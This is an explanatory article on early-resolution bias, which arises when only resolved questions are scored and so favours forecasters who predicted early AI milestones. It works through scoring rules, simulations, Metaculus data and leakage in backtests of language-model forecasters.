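# Early-resolution bias in the track records of AI timeline forecasters

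## How forecasts of dates are made and scored

Early-resolution bias distorts the track records of people who forecast when things will happen. It matters to anyone judging a claim that events have proved an artificial intelligence (AI) forecaster right. At any given time, the milestones that came early can be scored, while those that will come late are still open. Counting only settled cases therefore favours the forecaster who put more probability on early dates, even if a rival who expected later dates had the better forecast.

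*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gave the effect its name. Public track records of AI predictions can have this bias. AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks the predictions of well-known people in the field, computes hit rates only from predictions that have resolved as true or false. A prediction that something will happen by 2035 can count as a hit in 2026 if it has come true, but it cannot yet count as a miss.

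Finding this bias in a record is a reason to rescore it, but doesn't show that forecasters who predicted later dates were right. AI reached several milestones in 2025 and 2026 sooner than most forecasters expected, and anyone who had given them high odds earned the credit.

### Date questions and deadline questions

Metaculus is an online platform that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people. Its questions about timing are usually either deadline questions, which have a yes-or-no answer ("Will X happen by Y?"), or date questions, which call for a date ("When will X occur?").

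Forecasters have answered both about the same AI milestone. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, with $1 million for the solution of each. On the deadline question Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025, the combined forecast was 0.8%. The date question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication of the result in a peer-reviewed journal. People answer it with a forecast distribution, which is a set of probabilities for every possible date. It is convenient to write it as G(t), the probability that the event happens by time t. In June 2026 the combined forecast of 17 people looked like this:

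| Date t | G(t), probability that the event happens by then |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 26.5% |
| December 2035 | 50% |
| August 2045 | 75% |
| January 2070 | 92.7% |

Each row answers a deadline question. The forecasters give a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, and the chance of a date between the start of 2030 and December 2035 is the difference between two rows, 23.5%. The 7.3% not covered by any row is the chance of a date after January 2070 or never. The full curve can't be recovered from one deadline answer, which fixes only a single point, so two people who both say "26.5% by 2030" may disagree about every later date.

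A forecaster's probabilities for several deadlines give a rough version of the whole curve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Subtraction gives 38% for the years between the 2027 and 2030 deadlines, 40% for the decade after that and 20% for later or never. The institute put the same question to a panel of AI experts, and the median expert gave 20.4% by 2030 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 60% by 2040. Mayland's G(t) is higher at both dates, so he is the early forecaster of the two and the median expert is the late one. These labels are relative, so Mayland would be the late forecaster next to someone who gave 70% by 2030.

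The milestone came on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, break down in some cases. OpenAI credited an unreleased internal model and said the problem was roughly 90 years old.

Whether a forecast about this event can be scored yet depends on the question's resolution criteria. On Mayland's reading of the panel's question, a problem counts as solved when the Clay Institute declares it solved, and Clay waits at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven solved before, the gap was seven years. Unless Clay relaxes its rule, a proof from September 2026 cannot lead to a "yes" before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve "no". A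 forecaster who said in late 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years would be scored as wrong on that question, even though AI produced the proof in that time.

### When an answer can arrive

The date of an election is known in advance, and once the votes are counted, all the forecasts can be scored together, whoever won. Some AI questions work the same way. Metaculus asked what the highest score held by any model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of AI ability, would be on 31 August 2026, so high and low forecasts came due on the same day.

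A technical milestone is an unscheduled event. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) groups technological breakthroughs with volcanic eruptions, wars and insolvencies as events of this kind. A question about whether such an event will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only after the deadline has passed. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030* resolves "yes" if a qualifying proof becomes public at any time before 1 January 2030, and it cannot resolve "no" until that date. An older Manifold market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a deadline at the end of June 2025 and resolved "no" on 1 July.

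The wait can be much longer for date questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is due to stay open until 1 January 2200 if no such system appears, and in June 2025 forecasters put a 1.7% probability on it taking longer than that. A person who answered "not this century" could be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right before 2101. Less extreme forecasts have nearly the same problem. In October 2026 about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. They put the middle half of their probability between March 2028 and October 2036, and a quarter on later dates, which nobody can check for ten years.

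An event can happen before a question's deadline, and the question's wording determines whether that resolves it "yes" or "no". Metaculus once asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The question could resolve "no" as soon as the rate fell below 5%, which happened before the period ended, but it could resolve "yes" only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from the platform by hand. They found 775 about scheduled events, 798 about unscheduled events where the only possible early outcome was that the event happened, and 197 where the only possible early outcome was that the event was ruled out. The remaining 235 were ambiguous, in some cases because either outcome could come early. For example, a football club can clinch the league or drop out of contention before the last match. Most AI milestone questions are like the 798 that could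 resolve early only if the event happened.

### Scores and calibration

Scoring a forecast means turning a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious method, which uses the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened as the score, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is one in six scores an average of 0.72 per roll by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe.

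The log score, a proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero on a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. Under this rule, the honest answer on the die averages −0.45 and the 5% answer averages −0.54. The rule heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Some papers, including *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), flip the sign and call the result log loss, so lower is better.

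The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Published Brier scores are not always comparable, because a version for questions with several possible answers adds up the squared differences for all of them. On a question with two answers, this version gives twice the yes-or-no score, according to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*.

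Applied to the 2030 deadline for a Millennium Prize Problem, the two rules give Mayland and the median expert these scores:

| Forecast for 2030 | Log score if "yes" | Log score if "no" | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | −1.59 | −0.23 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Differences in log score are easier to read in bits. A difference of one bit means one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. A "yes" would put Mayland 0.97 bits ahead of the median expert, since 40% is almost double 20.4%. A "no" would put the median expert ahead by 0.41 bits, but the question could not resolve "no" until the deadline had passed.

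For a date question, the log score uses probability density, which is the probability per unit of time around the date the event happened. If one forecaster gave 10% per year around that date and another gave 5%, the first is one bit ahead. Metaculus questions cover a limited range of dates, and if the event falls outside the range, the forecast is scored as it would be on a yes-or-no question. The Millennium question's range starts in 2030. If an AI proof met the question's terms before then, the June 2026 forecast, which gave that outcome 26.5%, would score the natural logarithm of 0.265, about −1.33.

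A proper scoring rule stays proper only if all outcomes get the same weight. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The platform averages each person's score over the life of a question. If the average stopped on the day of the landing, a forecaster could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering the forecast as the deadline approached, because only a "yes" can end the question early. To prevent this, Metaculus counts each day between an early answer and the scheduled close as a zero. If the landing comes one year into a five-year question, an accurate forecaster earns about a fifth of what the same forecast would have earned over the full five years. This is why people who were right sometimes complain about small scores.

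Calibration is the match, across many forecasts, between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they rate at 30% happen. Hoga and Lehmann measured calibration for 202 Metaculus forecasters, using only questions that had to be settled by the time they collected the data. Among events the forecasters rated at 25%, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened and 17.1% of the unscheduled ones. Their forecasts were nearly right for scheduled events, such as elections, but too high for events that could happen at any time.

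Good calibration does not require much skill. About 26% of the unscheduled events in that sample happened, so a person who answered 26% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events were more likely. Measuring calibration also requires many questions, and most people known for their views on AI have made only a handful of predictions precise enough to score. Comparing their log scores or Brier scores on the same questions is more informative.

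### Events that have not happened yet

Medical researchers have long faced the problem of unfinished records. Suppose a trial follows ten patients for five years. Four die, after one, two, three and four years, and six are alive when the study ends. The four who died survived two and a half years on average. That figure badly understates survival among all ten, whose average would be four years even if the other six had died the day after the study ended. Statisticians call those six survival times censored, meaning that they are unknown because the patients were still alive when the study ended.

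An AI milestone is also censored if it has not happened by the cutoff date, the day on which someone reads and scores the track record. Lehmann draws this parallel but notes a limit. Patients in a trial form a population, so a doctor can estimate how long its members tend to live. The events in a forecasting record may be unrelated, and a Moon landing, a new wolf listing under US wildlife law and a proof in mathematics share no typical waiting time that could be estimated. In both settings, though, a censored case still provides information. The scorekeeper knows that the event did not happen by the cutoff date t, and every forecast distribution assigned that outcome a probability, 1 − G(t).

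## Why scoring only resolved questions favours early forecasters

Scoring only resolved questions leaves out the probability that each forecaster gave to the event taking a long time to happen. Hypothetical events show most clearly how this affects comparisons between forecasters, because their true odds are known.

### A worked example

Suppose two people forecast the dates of 1,000 unrelated events. The waiting times are exponential with an average of 20 years, which means that an event that has not happened yet is equally likely to happen in the next month however long the wait has been. The late forecaster predicts the true average of 20 years for every event, while the early forecaster predicts 5. After 5 years, a scorekeeper scores only the events that have happened.

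If the average wait is m years, the probability that an event happens by time t is 1 − e^(−t/m), and the probability density at t is (1/m)e^(−t/m). The scores follow in three steps:

1. After 5 years, 1 − e^(−5/20) of the events have happened, or 22.1%. The scorekeeper has 221 events to score and leaves out 779.
2. Those 221 events took 2.4 years on average (20 − 5 × 0.779/0.221). This is far below 20 because no event that took longer than 5 years can be among them.
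3. The log score for an event at time t is the natural logarithm of the density, −ln m − t/m. The average over the 221 events is −ln 5 − 2.4/5 = −2.09 for the early forecaster and −ln 20 − 2.4/20 = −3.12 for the late one.

Higher is better, so the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of four wins by 1.03, which is 1.48 bits per event.

Adding more events would not remove the bias, because the early forecaster's density is higher at every date before 9.2 years. The early forecaster therefore wins on each of the 221 events and would also win on any added to them. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, found the same problem with forecasts of financial losses. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 2,000 observations each from a bell curve and scored only the observations far out in the lower tail. In almost every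 data set, the true bell curve lost to a wrong forecast that put more probability in that tail.

Waiting does help, but slowly:

| Record read after | Events that have happened | Early forecaster's mean log score | Late forecaster's mean log score | Early forecaster's lead, bits per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22.1% | −2.09 | −3.12 | 1.48 |
| 10 years | 39.3% | −2.53 | −3.22 | 1.01 |
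| 20 years | 63.2% | −3.28 | −3.41 | 0.19 |
| 40 years | 86.5% | −4.36 | −3.68 | −0.97 |
| All events have happened | 100% | −5.61 | −4.00 | −2.33 |

The late forecaster doesn't take the lead until almost 23 years have passed and 68% of the events have happened. The less accurate forecaster can therefore have the better score even when the record includes most of the events.

### The forecast that scores best

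The example is one case of a general result. Suppose F(t) is the true probability that an event happens by time t, f(t) is the true density, and c is the cutoff date. Events that happened before c follow the distribution f(t)/F(c), which is the true distribution cut off at c and scaled up so that it adds to 1. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the distribution that the scored events come from. If the scorekeeper uses only events before c, the best report is f(t)/F(c) for dates up to c, with no probability on any later date.

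For the log score, the proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which Diks and colleagues also rely on. For any other forecast with density g(t), x is the ratio of g(t) to the cut-off density f(t)/F(c). Over the scored events, the average of x is G(c), the probability the forecast assigns to the event happening before the cutoff. The forecast's average lead over the cut-off distribution is therefore at most G(c) − 1, which is never positive.

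In the example, someone who reported the cut-off distribution would score −1.61 and beat both forecasters. Someone who knew nothing about the events and said that each would happen within five years, with every day equally likely, would also beat them. That forecast scores ln(1/5), which differs from the first score only in the third decimal place. Both people would have predicted that all 1,000 events would happen within five years, but 779 did not.

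The early forecaster's lead comes from the same source. The log score on a resolved event is the sum of two parts:

ln g(t) = ln G(c) + ln [g(t)/G(c)]

The first part depends only on how much probability the forecaster put before the cutoff, and the second on how well the forecaster spread that probability over the dates before it. The early forecaster put 63.2% before the cutoff and the late forecaster put 22.1%, so their first parts are −0.46 and −1.51. Their second parts are −1.63 and −1.61, so the late forecaster did slightly better there. The early forecaster's whole lead therefore comes from putting more probability before the cutoff.

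Counting how many events had happened by the cutoff is a direct check on that amount. The share was 22.1%, exactly as the late forecaster said. Scoring only the resolved events leaves out this evidence. Diks and colleagues include it by also scoring the probability each forecast gave to the unscored region. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* extends their method to many other scoring rules.

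### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasters of floods, earthquakes and financial crashes face a closely related problem. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public usually checks forecasts only after a disaster. If so, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial about their failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

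Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated observations. Each was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could see in advance and a larger part that nobody could. One forecaster used the visible part correctly. Another ignored it and always gave the same overall distribution. A third, the "extremist", saw what the skilled forecaster saw but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge error on a scale where about two-thirds of observations fall between −1 and 1. The mean log scores, with the sign set so that higher is better, were:

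| Forecaster | All observations | Largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Same forecast every time | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist is last by a wide margin on the full data and first on the largest 5%.

When an AI milestone arrives early, people have a reason to look up who predicted it, but they seldom have a reason to look up who expected a year to pass without one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this tempts forecasters to exaggerate. An exaggerated forecast brings great personal benefit if the event occurs and carries no penalty while it hasn't, because nobody evaluates it.

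Both problems follow from a theorem in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011). If a scorekeeper multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true density multiplied by that weight and rescaled to integrate to 1. The forecaster's dilemma arises when the weight is 1 for large observations and 0 for the rest. Scoring only resolved questions sets the weight to 1 before the cutoff and 0 after it, so the best report is again f(t)/F(c).

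Keeping the open events in the average and giving everyone a zero for them does not change the ranking, as Lerch and colleagues note, because it multiplies every forecaster's average by the same number. In the 5-year versus 20-year example, the scores go from −2.09 and −3.12 to −0.46 and −0.69, and the 5-year forecaster, who is wrong, still ranks first.

Hoga and Lehmann show that forecasters who prefer early rewards to late ones apply similar weights themselves, even if the scorekeeper doesn't. Suppose an event is equally likely on any day of the next ten years, and a forecaster who discounts future rewards at 10% a year gets a score as soon as it happens. Under the scoring rule Hoga and Lehmann use, which extends the Brier score to dates, this forecaster does best by giving a 62% probability to the first five years, although the honest figure is 50%. The more impatient the forecaster, the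 more probability moves to the earliest possible date.

This temptation changes the forecasts themselves, so a scorekeeper can't easily undo it afterwards. Early-resolution bias, as Lehmann points out, arises only when someone compiles the record, and a better choice of questions removes it. The two can add up, because a forecaster may move dates closer to the present in the hope of early credit, and a scorekeeper who counts only resolved questions will then give that credit.

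### Deadline questions read before the deadline

Yes-or-no forecasts have the same problem. Suppose both forecasters estimate the probability that each of the 1,000 events in the example will happen within ten years. The late forecaster says 39.3%, which is the true probability, and the early forecaster says 86.5%. After five years, 221 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" before the deadline. On these questions, the early forecaster has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.02, while the late forecaster has 0.37 (lower is better).

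By the deadline five years later, another 172 questions have resolved "yes", and 607 then resolve "no". The early forecaster's Brier score rises to 0.46 and the late forecaster's falls to 0.24.

Hit rates are cruder than Brier scores, and scoring only resolved questions distorts them more. Suppose the early forecaster had predicted that every event would happen within ten years, and the late forecaster had predicted that none would. After five years, the early forecaster has 221 hits and no misses, and the late forecaster has the reverse. At the ten-year deadline, the early forecaster has been right 393 times and the late forecaster 607 times.

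Claims about AI with a 2035 deadline are now at most halfway to that deadline. Until then, they can resolve only if the event in question happens. That would make a claim that it will happen by 2035 true and a claim that it won't false, and both outcomes favour the early forecaster.

When only resolved questions are scored, perfectly calibrated forecasters will appear to underestimate how often things happen. After five years, all of the late forecaster's 39.3% predictions that had resolved had come true. Lehmann gives an example from California, where the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given a less than 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 within the 30 years. Ridgecrest alone makes the forecast look too low, but a forecaster who gives 10% to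 each of many areas should expect some of them to have a large earthquake. Nobody can count the areas without one until 2038.

In bets about AI, too, often only one side can win early. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms of a bet on whether inflation-adjusted US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on "yes", and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 on "no". The "yes" side wins as soon as official figures for any quarter meet the condition. The "no" side can't win until the figures for the last quarter of 2033 come out, which the parties expect in early 2034.

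The bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. In 100 independent, fairly priced bets on these terms, the "yes" side would eventually win about 20 and lose about 80. Anyone counting the settled bets in 2030 would find only "yes" wins, and might conclude that the people who bet on explosive growth had never been wrong.

Someone who bets that AI won't reach a given ability by a certain date can lose early but can't win until that date. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1. Less than a year later, he wrote that he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Litt is usually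 seen as a sceptic about AI hype, and his change of mind is evidence that AI improved faster than he had expected. But if progress had stalled, Besiroglu would have had no reason to concede with almost four years left, and outsiders would have heard nothing about the bet.

### When the bias is large, small or absent

In the two-part formula, the early forecaster's head start is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasters put before the cutoff. In the 5-year versus 20-year example, it is 2 bits per event at the beginning, 1.5 bits after five years and 0.2 bits after forty. It shrinks because almost all of both forecasters' probability eventually lies before the cutoff. Neither forecaster gets a head start if both gave the same probability to dates before the cutoff, however much they disagree about later dates.

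A real disagreement between forecasters can produce a scoring advantage of similar size. Dan Mayland gave a 40% chance on the 2030 question about the Millennium Prize Problems, almost double the median expert's 20.4%. If two forecasters differed by that much on many questions, counting only events before 2030 would give the early forecaster an advantage of almost one bit per event.

The bias disappears if a question's outcome doesn't affect whether the question is in the record. This is true of scheduled events, and of deadline questions once all their deadlines have passed. In a mixed record, the size of the bias depends on how many questions have deadlines after the cutoff date and how much the forecasters disagree on them.

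The bias also depends on how predictable the events are. When Lerch and colleagues made most of each observation predictable, the extremist no longer won, even on the largest 5%. The same applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose a company is almost certain to launch a product in about three years, and a careless forecaster confidently says one year. That forecaster has put almost no probability on the right date and gets a terrible score, even if only resolved events are scored. The bias does the most harm when forecasts have to be wide, as they are for AI milestones that may be five or thirty years away.

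For some questions, the bias is reversed and favours low probabilities, because only a "no" can come early. In Hoga and Lehmann's example, Alice leads Bob by one game to none in a best-of-three match. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 75% chance of winning and Bob has 25%. After the second game, either Alice has won or the match is level and still open, so the question "Will Bob win?" can't resolve "yes" by then. If only the matches finished by that point were scored, the best-scoring forecast would be 100% for Alice and 0% for Bob. A question about whether a company will keep its lead in AI until 2030 is similar, because the company can lose its lead on any day but can't be shown to have kept it until the end. Scoring such questions early favours the people who expected the company to lose its lead.

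Real events are also less tidy than the 1,000 in the example. Charles Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that seven of 41 AI date questions had resolved, six of them early. Dillon warned that selection would produce this pattern, and added that AI milestones tend to move together. If one breakthrough brings several milestones forward, a forecaster can get credit for several correct predictions because of a single surprise.

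A record can favour late forecasters for other reasons. In jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, most of the predictions about 2025 turned out to have overestimated AI. All of their deadlines had passed or were about to, so early-resolution bias was not hiding the failures. But jessicata notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year or so are more likely to be the ones who expect impressive AI, and this selection counts against early forecasters. One of the failures was a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, but a simple count of hits and misses treats the forecast the same as one that was wrong by decades.

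### When the early forecaster deserves to win

Nothing in this argument shows that an early forecaster is wrong. Run the 1,000-event example again, but this time let the true average wait be 5 years, so that the early forecaster is right. After five years, 63.2% of the events have happened, with an average wait of 2.1 years. On those events, the early forecaster scores −ln 5 − 2.1/5 = −2.03 and the late forecaster scores −ln 20 − 2.1/20 = −3.10. The early forecaster wins again, and deserves to. The lead also survives when the remaining events happen:

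| True average wait | Events that happened within 5 years | Resolved events only: early / late | All events in the end: early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 221 of 1,000 | −2.09 / −3.12 | −5.61 / −4.00 |
| 5 years | 632 of 1,000 | −2.03 / −3.10 | −2.61 / −3.25 |

The resolved-only scores are nearly the same in both rows, so someone who saw only those scores could hardly tell whether the early forecaster was right or badly wrong. The two cases are easy to distinguish by the number of events that had happened, which was 632 in one and 221 in the other. To judge an early forecaster's winning record, a reader therefore needs to know how many other events that forecaster expected by now.

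A Metaculus question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how forecasters can earn credit fairly. In June 2026, forecasters there gave a 26.5% probability to a published AI solution before 2030. On 28 August, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If a journal publishes a proof that meets the question's terms before 2030, anyone who had put 53% on that outcome will finish one bit ahead of the Metaculus forecast. They will deserve that lead because they would have finished 0.65 bits behind if 2030 had arrived without such a proof.

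## How large the bias has been in real forecasting data

Early-resolution bias has been as small as about one percentage point, on a general forecasting site, and large enough to reverse the direction of the result for a small set of AI questions. Its size depends mainly on how many of the scored questions had not yet reached their deadlines.

### A perfect forecaster who looks wrong

Lehmann first looked for the bias in a simulation, where the right answers are known. It contains 100,000 unrelated events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates, and a forecaster who knows every distribution exactly. Each event has a random deadline, and on the first day the forecaster states the probability that the event will happen by then. Lehmann then checks the record ten times, at equal intervals, to see how often the events happened at each level of stated probability.

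This forecaster can't tell which events will happen but should be perfectly calibrated. In the same way, someone who knows exactly how a coin is weighted can't call the next toss but will be right about the share of heads over many tosses. At each of the first nine readings, however, events appear to have happened more often than forecast. Although the forecasts are the same at every reading, they match the outcomes only at the tenth, when every deadline has passed.

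If questions can resolve early only as "yes", the bias raises the share of "yes" answers in the record by s(1 − p), where s is the share of scored questions whose deadlines are still in the future and p is the share of the other scored questions that resolved "yes". Every question in the first group resolved "yes", because a "no" can't be scored before the deadline. The share of "yes" answers in the whole record is therefore p + s(1 − p) instead of p.

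### The bias on Metaculus

Lehmann then examined every yes-or-no question that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. The data covered 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 questions. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after the data were collected. One of them asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they had done in August 2021. Another asked whether the US government would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025.

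Including those 35 events made the events at any given level of forecast appear to happen 1.47 percentage points more often. Lehmann points out that the direction was certain in advance, because all 35 events had happened. The formula gives a shift of similar size. The 35 events were 1.7% of the total, and about 28% of the events on Metaculus that had to be settled by then had happened, judging by the scheduled and unscheduled events that Hoga and Lehmann classified. These figures imply a shift of 1.2 points if every question counts equally. Lehmann's estimate need not match this exactly, because it is based on individual forecasts, and some questions attract many more of them than others.

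An error of 1.47 points would rarely change anyone's opinion of a forecaster. But Metaculus is an easy case, because most of its resolved questions are about the near future. In the data that Hoga and Lehmann used, collected in the same month, the median forecast looked 118 days ahead. Predictions about AI timelines often look ahead ten years or more, so a much larger share of the ones that have resolved may have done so before their deadlines. The formula shows what would happen if 28% of the other questions still resolved "yes":

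| Share of scored questions with deadlines still in the future | Percentage points added to the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (Metaculus, August 2024) | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.2 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 36 |

Lehmann writes in a footnote that Metaculus corrects its public track record for the bias. Metaculus does not describe the correction in its general FAQ, but warns there that a question's listed resolution date is "often nothing more than an approximation". Anyone repeating the correction with the raw data therefore has to check the deadline in each question's wording. The correction also doesn't apply to counts that people make themselves from resolved questions.

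### Forty-one date questions about AI

Charles Dillon's study of AI questions on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy (2023) dates to July 2021, shows a much larger effect. Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 of the platform's AI questions. For each one, he took the combined forecast a quarter of the way through the question's scheduled life. This excluded late forecasts, made when the answer is almost known.

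Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved. Six of those resolved early, five of them before the date by which forecasters had given the event only a 25% chance of happening. With good forecasts, about a quarter of all events should come that early, but five of the seven resolved ones did. Anyone who looked only at those seven would conclude that AI was moving much faster than the forecasters had expected.

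Dillon then went back to all 41 questions and asked how likely the forecasters had thought it that each would have resolved by the time of the study. He had only the quartiles of each forecast, so he could sort the questions into four bands but could not give exact probabilities. The expected numbers below follow from the edges of each band:

| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Expected to have resolved | Had resolved |
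|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The forecasters had expected between about 6 and 16 of the questions to resolve, and 7 did. Using the midpoint of each question's band, the expected number is 10.9. This reverses the apparent lesson, because on the full list AI milestones arrived at about the expected rate or more slowly.

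Seven is inside the range, so the table can't prove that the forecasters expected too many resolutions, but they are unlikely to have expected too few. Even if the 11 questions in the upper three bands were all at the bottom of their bands, the forecasters would have expected fewer than seven resolutions only if they had given the other 30 an average chance below 4.2%. If the 11 were in the middle of their bands, they alone would account for 7.1 expected resolutions.

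The clearest shortfall was among the five questions that forecasters thought most likely to have resolved, of which only two had. If each had exactly a 75% chance and they were independent, two or fewer would resolve about 10% of the time. Comments on Metaculus suggested that a third question should perhaps have resolved too. Under the same assumptions, three or fewer would resolve 37% of the time, so Dillon put little weight on the finding.

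The platform's delays in resolving questions are another reason for caution. Someone who had written many of the unresolved AI questions told Dillon of a plan to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later that had not happened. Because overdue questions stay open for reasons unrelated to when the event happened, some open questions may be about events that have already occurred. Some questions also had strict terms. In one case, researchers had met the technical requirements but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. In other cases, nobody appeared to have tried the task.

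The study also covered two types of question for which Dillon did not expect the same selection problem. One was a set of yes-or-no questions, also 41 by coincidence, on whether a development would occur by a given date. All the deadlines were less than a year away, with a median of 77 days. The combined forecasts implied that 17.5 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of 11 or fewer occurring would have been 2.5%. The more cautious forecast at the 25th percentile of forecasters on each question implied a total of 13.7, which would have made the chance 25%. If any of these questions had entered the record because of an early "yes", removing them would have left fewer than 11 occurrences and made the shortfall look larger.

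The other type of question asked for a number, such as how many machines would pass a speed test. Sixteen of these questions had clear implications for the pace or safety of AI. Progress was faster or less safe than forecast on eight of them, and slower or safer on the other eight. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. The forecasters were overconfident, but their errors did not lean consistently in either direction.

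Dillon called all this weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters expected AI developments too soon. AI events tend to be correlated, so the 2.5% figure overstates how surprising the shortfall was. The study also covers the record only up to a point more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the same forecasters were too early or too late about later events.

Later reviews of AI forecasts on Metaculus also used resolved questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, the platform's own review, covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical answers, and found that the combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Studies like these can show that forecasters have some skill. But unless the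 questions all came due on fixed dates, showing whether forecasters expected milestones too early or too late requires a count like Dillon's.

### Test questions that give away their answers

The same selection affects tests of AI forecasting systems. Because waiting for new events is slow, researchers often use backtesting, in which they give a system only the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have since been settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not yet be confirmed in 2035.

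Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, because the fact that a question can be graded reveals its answer. Sometimes that answer is "no", as with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system can infer from a 2025 grading date that she did not.

They found leakage in two published sets of test questions:

| Test set | How the questions were selected | Share with leaked answers |
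|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues (2024) | Resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 | At least 3.8% |
| Tao and colleagues (2025) | Resolved by August 2024 | At least 10% |

One question in the first set asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The set included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and by then this one could only have resolved "yes".

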